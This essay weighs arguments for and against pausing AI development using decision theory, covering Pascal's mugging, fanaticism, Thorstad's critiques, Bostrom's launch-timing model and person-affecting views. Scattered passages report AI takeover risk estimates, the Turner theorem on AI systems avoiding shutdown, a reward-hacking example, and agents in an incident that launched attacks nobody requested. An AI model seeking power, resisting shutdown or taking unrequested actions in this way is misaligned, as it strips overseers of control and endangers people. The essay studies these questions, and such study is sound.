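In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who gives God's existence any chance at all should try to believe, since faith requires little sacrifice and its reward is infinite. The many-gods objection is that we can just as easily imagine a god who punishes faith, or two possible gods who each damn believers in the other. The wager gives no reason to prefer one of these gods. Appeals to astronomical stakes for and against pausing AI have the same form, with 10⁵² lives in place of infinite rewards.

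David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written a series of criticisms of longtermism, calls this kind of contest the naming game in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He invents a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. He points out that the sensible reply is to say that Carol's reign is wildly implausible, rather than to invent a benevolent Darryl. Similarly, the accelerationist and the pause advocate can settle their exchange only by arguing about which scenario is likelier.

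Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for the finite version of the problem. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, and promises to bring back ten times that amount the next day. Pascal refuses and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at perhaps one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal refuses again because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres.

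The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for it. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

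Pascal reasons well about the livres, because he lowers the probability when the promise grows. He goes wrong by naming a single probability to cover every possible promise, which lets the mugger choose the prize afterward. Someone arguing about AI can make the same mistake by estimating Δ for a future on Earth, with 10¹⁶ lives, and then raising V to 10⁵² without re-estimating Δ. The claim that a two-year pause decides whether simulated minds fill a supercluster is much stronger than the claim that it affects whether people survive on Earth, so it deserves a lower probability.

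Lowering the probability doesn't always solve the problem, because some huge prizes are not ridiculous. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the dialogue to a present-day pub, where a stranger wants Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but real chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than on magic.

### Fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

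Decision theorists call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance, to a certain modest good. Some philosophers accept the label. One argument for fanaticism uses a series of small trades. Most people would swap the certainty of saving one life for a 99 percent chance of saving 1,000. They should then presumably swap that for a slightly smaller chance (99 percent of 99 percent) of saving a million. After 3,437 such trades, the chance of success is below one in a quadrillion, and the prize is a number of lives with more than 10,000 digits. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certainty of saving one life.

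Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that there are only three ways to respond, all of them unattractive. One is to accept the last gamble, which they call recklessness. Another is timidity, which means refusing one of the trades and so holding that no prize, however large, could make up for a slight drop in probability. The third is to say that each gamble is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of their paper, shows how odd timidity looks in everyday life with the example of someone who stays at home because a car might kill her on the way to the shops.

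Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that recklessness is the least bad of these. Anyone who avoids it has to turn down attractive trades and, in his view, usually becomes absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* describes pairs of probabilities, as close together as you like, where such a person prefers a minuscule good at the higher probability to an astronomical good at the lower one. For someone who rejects fanaticism, whether to take a gamble today may also depend on how well life went for people in ancient Egypt, whom she cannot affect. She might even know that she would take the gamble whatever she learned about Egypt, and still not prefer it now.

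These are real drawbacks, but accepting fanaticism has drawbacks too. It leaves people open to the mugger, and it may leave them with no guidance at all. In a later paper, *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence may support a spread of possible futures so extreme that their expected value is undefined. An average normally settles on a value as one includes rarer outcomes. If the value of unlikely futures, good or bad, grows faster than their probability shrinks, the average never settles, and expected value theory cannot rank any real option above another. The two-year pause has had a definite expected value so far only because V was fixed in advance.

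The simplest alternative is to ignore chances below some threshold. As Thorstad recounts, the Marquis de Condorcet put the threshold at about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel at one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Condorcet's threshold is 20 billion times Monton's, and most of the hard cases fall between the two. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. A 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe consists of many more specific chances, such as a takeover on a particular day by a particular method. If there were ten million such scenarios, their average probability would be one in a billion, and someone who carelessly applied Borel's threshold to each scenario separately would ignore the whole danger.

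Another alternative is to put a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point extra lives add almost nothing. This defeats the mugger, who can no longer promise enough, but it has little effect on the case for a pause. If no future could be worth more than a trillion lives, a pause that raised the odds of a good future by one percentage point would still be worth up to ten billion lives, about 80 times the 124 million it would lose in the present. With the same one-point gain, the case for a pause would fail only if the ceiling were below about 12 billion lives.

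Some theories of value limit the importance of numbers in a less arbitrary way. Average utilitarians care about how well off people are on average, so a vast future matters to them only if its people are better or worse off than the rest. But Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that such theories work almost like theories that add value up if enough other beings exist whatever we do. If a quintillion creatures have already lived, adding a million people changes the average about a million times as much as adding one. Earth alone has held quintillions of insects and other animals at a time. If those count, an average utilitarian can't easily dismiss 10¹⁶ future lives, although she will value them by how much better or worse they are than the average animal life.

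### Tarsney's threshold

Tarsney tries to keep expected value for ordinary decisions without obeying the mugger. He starts from stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anyone disputes. It requires choosing one option over another if, for every level of value, the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching it, and for some level a better chance. By itself, the principle settles few choices. It doesn't rank saving one life for certain against a coin toss to save three, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one life but the coin toss is more likely to save three.

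The principle becomes more powerful once we include everything the choice doesn't affect. A person who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know that total, because she doesn't know how many beings live in distant galaxies or how their lives are going. Suppose it could lie anywhere in a range of trillions of lives. The certain gain of one life lifts the world to any given total in that range if the rest of the world falls short by one life or less. The coin toss for three lives does so if the shortfall is three lives or less and the coin lands the right way. A shortfall of three or less is about three times as likely as a shortfall of one or less, so even after halving for the coin, the gamble is one and a half times as likely to make up the shortfall. This is true for every total, as long as the probabilities fall off slowly at both ends of the range. The gamble therefore dominates,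 and she ought to take it.

This argument fails when a gamble is very unlikely to succeed. A gamble that succeeds one time in a quadrillion can't raise the chance of reaching any given total by more than one in a quadrillion, however large the prize. Suppose the alternative is to save 124 million people for certain, and the uncertainty about the rest of the world is spread evenly over 10¹⁶ lives. Saving those people raises the chance of reaching a total in the middle of that range by about one in 80 million. A gamble less likely to succeed than that cannot dominate the certain rescue, and Tarsney's principle permits people either to decline it or to accept it.

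The threshold depends on how uncertain someone is about the rest of the world. If the uncertainty covers 10²² lives, the threshold falls to about one in 80 trillion, and fewer long shots are optional. So what a person must do depends partly on her ignorance of distant galaxies, a problem similar to Wilkinson's complaint about Egypt. Tarsney admits that this seems implausible at first, but defends it. His theory also gives no guidance on gambles below the threshold, such as the mugger's. But it does explain why we can take ordinary risks seriously and still refuse to pay the mugger.

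### Whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny

Critics sometimes call every appeal to existential risk a Pascal's mugging. Whether that is fair depends on which probability they mean: the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, the chance that a pause changes the outcome, or the chance that one person's effort decides whether a pause happens.

Prominent estimates of the chance of catastrophe are far from tiny. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay calling for a pause, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He says the figure reflects how many basic disagreements about AI remain unresolved, and he does not claim it is precise.

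Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions that matter and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 10 percent in the coming year (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and, if AI companies take no proactive steps, near 50 percent over three years (EconoTimes 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*).

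Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists some lower figures of 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20 percent from Musk, and 25 percent from Amodei. Hinton's figure is for extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly". None is a measurement, but they show that the example's one-in-five chance of a bad future is not an extreme assumption.

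Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes one of the main arguments behind such figures, that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it at humanity's expense. He replies that this treats three separate claims as one. The first, that power would help an AI system, may be true. The second is that the system would pursue power, and the third, which is much stronger, is that it would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

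Supporters of the argument often cite cases where training went wrong. In one experiment, a system rewarded when it saw no unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that such examples mostly come from simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

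Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They prove that if you shuffle the rewards an AI system attaches to different situations, then under most of the shuffles it does better by keeping more options open. Being shut down leaves only one option, so most of the shuffles favor avoiding it. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, which the system can never leave but where it can do things like count sheep. By the theorem's reasoning, most systems would now choose Dreamland. He says that if this seems silly, we can't learn much about how a trained system will behave by counting its options.

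The Dreamland case is a good objection to the theorem. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a model's answer to a moral question may not predict what it does as an agent. The agents in the Hugging Face incident launched attacks that nobody had requested, though this was a long way from disempowering humanity. More importantly, Thorstad argues that these arguments fail to establish their conclusion, which doesn't show that the conclusion is almost certainly false. A reader who was 95 percent sure that he was right, put the risk at zero in that case, and used Irving's figure for the other 5 percent would still estimate a 2.5 percent chance of catastrophe, and people insure their houses against smaller risks.

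### Whether a pause, or one campaigner, would change it

A high chance of catastrophe makes it easier for a pause to have a large effect, but does not guarantee one. To cut the risk by one percentage point, a pause has to remove only a fiftieth of a 50 percent risk, but two fifths of a 2.5 percent risk. Christiano seems to think that what companies do matters, since his three-year figure assumes that they take no proactive steps. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. That is a narrower measure than an international pause on training, and we cannot tell from his figures what the larger pause would achieve.

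A small Δ does not always mean a small chance of making a difference. Suppose a pause has a 3 percent chance of saving the future and a 2 percent chance of ruining it. Then Δ is one percentage point, but the chance that the pause matters is 5 percent. If both chances were 2.5 percent, Δ would be zero, but the decision would still be momentous. The problem would then be sign uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether the pause helps or harms, and the Pascal's mugging objection would not apply. That objection applies when somebody admits that a pause would almost certainly change nothing and rests the argument on the small remaining probability.

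Some people have far more influence than others. The table keeps V at 10¹⁶ and Δ at one percentage point, and the other figures are illustrative. It leaves out the present loss, which shrinks in the same proportion as the gain and so doesn't change the comparison.

| Who is deciding | Chance of deciding whether there is a pause | Resulting change in the odds | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments about to sign the treaty | 1 | 10⁻² | 100 trillion |
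| One of ten people who could slow AI down together | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ | 10 trillion |
| One of 10,000 members of a campaign with a 1 percent chance of success | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million |
| One of a million signatories to a petition with a 0.1 percent chance of success | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 100,000 |

The number in the second row comes from the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, in which Irving says you could probably list fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, whose agreement would be enough to slow AI down. The argument for a pause relies on a tiny probability for the campaigner, but not for one of those people or a government. Condorcet and Borel would tell the campaigner to ignore her chance of saving the future, while Monton would tell her to count it. The same is true of someone who gives up a career to lobby against a pause.

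The EA Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* replies that working to reduce such risks is not fundamentally different from voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, yet few people think voters are victims of a mugging. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about society as a whole. They say that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that wearing a helmet because of it isn't fanatical. They think a carefully spent billion dollars would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is at least ten times the cycling risk.

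The comparison with voting is fair when many people contribute to something that will probably matter if enough of them take part. Ten thousand campaigners who together have a 1 percent chance of success are in roughly that position, and it would be strange to call their campaign worthwhile but say that nobody has a reason to join it. The comparison is much less convincing for a lone donor whose plan would almost certainly fail even if everyone copied it. Campaigners' efforts also may not add up as votes do, since the ten-thousandth campaigner might achieve nothing or put people off.

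### Whether the future is as large as V assumes

V also depends on a probability. A future of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth requires humanity to last for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. *High risk, low reward*, another paper by Thorstad, examines how that number changes if the danger never goes away.

His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of all the centuries together is v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20 percent, the sum is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which comes to the value of four centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would be extraordinarily difficult, and if later risks stayed the same, it would raise the sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, or five centuries, only one more than before.

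The more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less future they should expect there to be to save. If the risk were 0.1 percent a century, the expected future would be 999 centuries, and cutting the risk by the same number of percentage points would be worth 200 times as much as it is at 20 percent. High estimates of existential risk usually appear in arguments that reducing it has astronomical value, but on this model they undermine that conclusion.

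Applied to the pause, the model gives a much smaller gain than 100 trillion lives. If a century is worth eight billion lives, about the present population, and the pause cuts this century's risk from 20 to 19 percent, the expected future grows from 4 centuries to 4.05, a gain of 400 million lives. That is only about three times the present loss of 124 million. The pause now breaks even at a Δ of about 0.3 percentage points, whereas the earlier calculation required only one chance in 80 million. If later centuries had only a billion people each, as Bostrom's estimate assumes, the gain would fall to 120 million, slightly less than the loss.

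Assuming that later centuries are better does not by itself restore the astronomical figure. Thorstad supposes that a century's value grows in proportion to the square of its distance from now. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is worth only about four and a half times as much as the present century. Without that growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth just over half as much as the present century.

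The most promising reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations enter a "time of perils" after they invent powerful technology, and become safe if they survive it. On this view, the value of a pause depends on how long the danger lasts and how far it falls, as these results from Thorstad's formula show.

| Risk of extinction per century | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
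|---|---|
| 20% forever | 400 million lives |
| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.01% | about 410 million |
| 20% this century, then 1% | 8 billion |
| 20% this century, then 0.01% | 800 billion |
| 20% this century, then one in ten million | 800 trillion |

Only the last row is on the same scale as the example, and it is eight times higher because it assumes eight billion people at a time. The example therefore already relied on this reply. Setting s at 0.8 and V at 10¹⁶ assumes that a world that gets through the arrival of advanced AI will be about two million times safer per century than the present one, and will stay that way for a billion years. An accelerationist who appeals to the lost galaxies needs the same assumption.

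Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such safety are weak. Humanity may grow wiser, but he sees no sign of this happening fast enough to cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, which are a very small part of the danger. It would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence, which is unlikely to be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that this argument treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most people who fear extinction are worried about new technology.

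He mentions in a footnote, but sets aside, the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. That possibility matters most in the dispute about pausing AI. If well-designed superintelligence would make the world permanently safe, the first attempt to build it could decide almost everything, and a better chance of getting it right would be enormously valuable. If it would be only one in a long series of dangerous inventions, the pause is worth hundreds of millions of lives at most. A single entity with that much power could also be a permanent tyranny, so lasting safety would not guarantee a good future.

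Permanent safety can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objects that Thorstad writes as though it were enough to call the time of perils "inconclusive", when even a 1 percent chance of it would keep the stakes very high. The arithmetic supports him, since 1 percent of the last row is eight trillion lives, and that row outweighs the first unless its probability is below about one in two million.

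Thorstad answers that the hypothesis combines several strong claims. Risk has to be very high now, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a billion years without exception. He doubts that the combination deserves a probability of even 1 percent. But these claims are less arbitrary than Carol's reign. Most people want humanity to survive and will probably continue to, so a civilization able to make itself safe would have a reason to do so. Assigning the hypothesis a probability below one in two million seems much too confident.

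Thorstad's better point is that each use of this move lowers the expected value. Suppose the arguer grants only a 1 percent chance that the world becomes permanently safe, a 1 percent chance that value adds up without limit, and a 1 percent chance that we ought to follow expected value when probabilities are this small. If those chances are independent, the 100 trillion expected lives from the two-year pause shrink to 100 million, fewer than the lives the pause would lose in the present.

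## Removing the far future to see whether the conclusion changes

If a few doubts about V can shrink the benefit of a pause from 100 trillion lives to 100 million, it makes sense to evaluate a pause without counting V at all. Setting V to zero in the formula would leave only the harm of the pause, which is unfair because people alive now would also die in an extinction. So we replace V with the present population, about 8.2 billion, and compare the people a pause might save from extinction with those who would die while waiting for better medicine.

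### How much safety a year of delay has to buy

According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. On the generous assumption that AI would end death from every cause, a year of delay would lead to 62 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives in expectation. A year of delay would therefore save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the risk by about 0.75 points.

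If the sum also includes 10¹⁶ future lives, a year of delay breaks even when it reduces risk by one chance in 160 million, or about 0.0000006 percentage points. A pause that reduces risk by more than 0.75 percentage points a year is worthwhile whether or not future people count, and one that reduces it by less than the smaller figure is not worthwhile in either case. Counting future people changes the verdict only between these two figures, but the upper one is more than a million times the lower.

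The table shows where several proposals fall, including the two Barnett used to explain which delays he would accept. All the changes in risk are illustrative.

| Proposal | Safety gained per year of delay | Net lives, counting only people alive now | Net lives, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay, risk falls by ten points | 10 points | +758 million | about +1,000 trillion |
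| Two-year pause, risk falls by one point | 0.5 points | −42 million | about +100 trillion |
| Ten-year delay, risk falls by one point | 0.1 points | −538 million | about +100 trillion |
| Two-year pause, risk rises by one point | −0.5 points | −206 million | about −100 trillion |

So with a Δ of one percentage point, the pause looks overwhelmingly good if future generations count, but does more harm than good if only living people do. Barnett can accept the one-year delay without taking a view about future generations, but he can reject the ten-year delay only by leaving them out.

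The present-day result is easily reversed, though. AI can cure people only if it doesn't kill them first, so a one-in-five chance of disaster reduces the expected number of lives lost to a two-year delay from 124 million to 99 million. That is still 17 million more than the pause would be expected to save. But if AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the pause would save more lives than it loses. The effectiveness of the medicine can therefore change the conclusion once V is removed, which it couldn't do while V was in the sum.

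Counting a surprisingly small number of future people also reverses the result. The two-year pause falls short by 42 million lives. Since it lowers the risk to each life by one percentage point, another 4.2 billion lives at stake would make up the difference. At the present rate of about 132 million births a year, that many children will be born in the next 32 years. Someone who cares about the next generation but has no opinion about settling galaxies could therefore support this pause.

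Shorter delays need a smaller reduction in extinction risk to be justified. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the effects of these waits using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. At 170,000 deaths a day, and counting only people now alive, the 60-day wait would have to lower extinction risk by about 0.26 percentage points to offset the deaths during the delay, and the 14-day wait by about 0.08.

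### Barnett's reasons for ignoring the far future

Barnett leaves out the far future because he thinks nobody can predict it. When governments debate housing rules or whether to go to war, he says, almost nobody would accept terrible losses over the coming decades for benefits over the next billion years. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years. He sees no reason to treat AI differently and is reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on living people for speculative gains.

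This is a sensible rule for most policies, whose effects fade or get lost among everything else that happens. Extinction is an exception, because if everyone dies this century, we know there will be no people in 500 years. The forecast that matters is whether AI will kill everyone within the next few years or decades, and Barnett has to make that forecast even when he counts only people alive today. His better answer is the replacement objection, that AI systems would carry on a civilization of their own after a takeover.

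He also rejects a general principle of caution before momentous events, because he can't find a case in which it clearly proved right. He doubts that the world would have been better off if Britain had industrialized much more slowly. He points out that governments usually have to coerce people to make a society cautious, and he prefers a presumption of liberty. But the Industrial Revolution carried little risk of killing everybody at once, so it's a poor test of a principle meant for such risks. After a disaster of that kind, nobody would be left to conclude that more caution had been needed.

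### Bostrom's risky operation

In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom argued that safety is the overriding priority for anyone who counts future people. In his 2026 paper on timing, he considers what is best for people who already exist, and his conclusions are much more favorable to speed. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill him if he doesn't have the operation, and he gains many healthy years if the surgery succeeds.

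His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without it. He supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007), with accidents and violence as the main dangers. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

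If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. A better quality of life after the launch would raise the limit, especially when the gain in years is small. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (November 2026) reports that Bostrom now gives a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and stresses that it is hypothetical, with no clinical evidence behind it. Using 1,200 years instead of 1,400 lowers the limit only from 97.1 to 96.7 percent.

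The 97 percent figure doesn't directly apply to a two-year pause, because it comes from comparing launching now with never launching. wolajacy cites Bostrom's line that everyone dies if nobody builds it to argue against a pause. But about 1.5 percent of living people would die over two years, so the line applies only if the pause becomes permanent.

Bostrom then lets safety improve with time. In this model, an initial risk of disaster, p₀, shrinks by the same fraction each year, while people go on dying at a yearly rate of m₀. After a successful launch the death rate drops to m₁. If r is the rate at which the risk shrinks, the best launch date is

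t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. In words, it pays to keep waiting as long as another year removes more risk of disaster than it adds through ordinary deaths. The table gives the best delay under his assumptions and two of his refinements. The fourth column discounts later years of life by 3 percent a year, and the last also makes life after the launch twice as good.

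| Initial risk | Risk removed each year | Basic model | With discounting | With discounting and a better life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% of what remains | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% of what remains | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 20% | 50% of what remains | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 5% of what remains | 8.8 years | 15 years | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 10% of what remains | 9.4 years | 11 years | 6.7 years |
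| 50% | 50% of what remains | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Discounting the future favors waiting, since most of the benefits of AI lie centuries ahead while a disaster would come soon. But if life after launch would be much better, discounting can favor launching sooner, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for that improvement.

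Extra years may also be worth less the more of them a person already has. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When Bostrom gives later years slightly less value, using a figure from health economics, the best delays become longer and launching at once is best in fewer cases. The same adjustment would lower the simple limit from 97 percent to about 93. Someone who thought that years after 70 added almost nothing would want to wait much longer. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age is unattractive now mostly because of illness and loss. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

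Bostrom's assumed death rate makes all these delays too short. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, so that people have 40 years left on average. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. The lower figure fits the next few years, because the world's population is fairly young and most of the deaths behind the 40-year average will come decades from now. The harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, so the current death rate of about 0.76 percent is the better one to use. With that rate, his formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of eight months in the table's second row. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be close to a decade. On those assumptions, a two-year pause would cut the risk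 from 20 to 16.2 percent, a drop of 3.8 points and well above the 1.5 points needed to justify it.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then a long period of little improvement. For a wide range of risks, the best plan in this model is to pause for months or a few years once such a system exists. In some cases it is also worth speeding up AI development beforehand, so that researchers reach the productive period sooner.

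He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AI development should move quickly at first and carefully near the end. He expects each year of a halt to frontier model training to add less safety now than it would near the end, unless today's models are already close to that stage. Christiano thinks they may be. In his interview with Patel, he gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI able to overthrow a government will exist within a year.

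Bostrom also considers a case where the finished system's danger is unknown. Its initial risk could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a further 20 percent. Very dangerous systems usually fail and fairly safe ones usually pass, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones. This is only useful if the people in charge are willing to wait when a test fails.

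He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses part of its lead for safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But the leading companies are at most a few months apart, so it couldn't last two years. He worries that a strictly enforced worldwide ban might become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere else. He is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers are idle. Such an agreement is quite close to the pause in the example.

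Besides the interests of future people, Bostrom leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, including digital minds with moral status, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He considers these relevant but thinks they would obscure simpler points. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since nobody can simply choose a launch date and a badly run pause could make things worse.

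### Accepting the risk on other people's behalf

Some readers still found the result alarming. One commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. If so, the simplest model treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave no one to have children.

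Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years, which is why he built the later models. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the expected results are the same. Such a lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, even if their chances were equal beforehand.

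The first reply is fair, but the commenter pointed out that the later models can also allow large risks. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, the best time to launch under the basic formula is after almost nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32 percent. The second reply is weaker, because developers who launch a system knowing that it has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone are doing more than letting technology progress. The commenter also wondered whether reapplying the model every year would give the same delay each time, so that the launch never happened. It wouldn't in the model's basic form, because the acceptable risk stays fixed while the actual risk falls toward it.

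Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, agrees that aligned superintelligence could probably extend life enormously, but he is appalled by Bostrom's paper. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey": readers will take away the bold claim that humanity should hurry, and when challenged Bostrom can retreat to the modest claim that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has told critics that he would not endorse that view, all things considered, though he thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others. Philosophers often examine one view at a time, and the title of Bostrom's paper does limit its scope to existing people. But he says that surgery is the right comparison without repeating that condition, and people are more likely to remember the comparison than the qualifications.

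Häggström's other objections concern what existing people want. Bostrom measures their interests almost entirely by the length and quality of their own lives and those of living people they love. Many people, including Häggström by his own account, also want humanity to continue. Another critic asked how a politician would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. A calculation of existing people's interests would show no loss, yet nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether there are any.

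Even slight concern for humanity's future can change the conclusion. If a one-year delay cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would result in a net loss of about 54 million lives among people alive today. The delay would still be worthwhile if each of 10¹⁶ future lives counted for more than about five millionths of a present one. This is awkward for the person-affecting view, which supports speed in such cases only if living people's wishes for humanity's future count for almost nothing.

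Häggström also raises the problem of consent, since a heart patient decides for himself whether to have an operation, but a superintelligence launch would put everyone at risk. He concedes that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper, although he does recognize that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually favors an earlier launch.

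The effect of a pause on a person's chance of survival depends heavily on age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.14 percent chance of dying during a two-year pause, so a pause that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point improves her odds considerably. An 80-year-old in the same country has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying in those two years and should prefer not to pause. This pause improves the odds for people whose yearly risk of death is below about 0.5 percent, a level people typically reach at around 50. Most of the world's population is younger than that, so a majority of living people would have a better chance of survival with the pause, even though 42 million more people would die in total.

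### What governments should spend on safety

Other researchers have left out future generations and reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of Bostrom's. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who defended mixed actions against DiGiovanni, argued in a 2023 paper that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of people alive today. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a government estimates a measure's cost per death prevented. US agencies are generally willing to spend more than $10 million to prevent one death.

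They suppose that a $400 billion package of measures would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 340 million Americans, that would save 340,000 expected lives, at about $1.2 million each. The package would be a bargain even if Americans gave no weight to foreigners or to people in the far future. The 0.1-point figure is an assumption, so their argument needs a defensible Δ as much as any other, but it would still succeed if the measures reduced the risk by only a fifth as much.

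Shulman and Thornley worry that the longtermist argument goes too far, since it implies that governments should lower existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which voters would not accept. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much, and that longtermists should support it in politics. They still leave a small role for concern about the future, because citizens may be willing to pay a little for things like refuges, which would protect too few people to be good value for people alive today but might help humanity survive.

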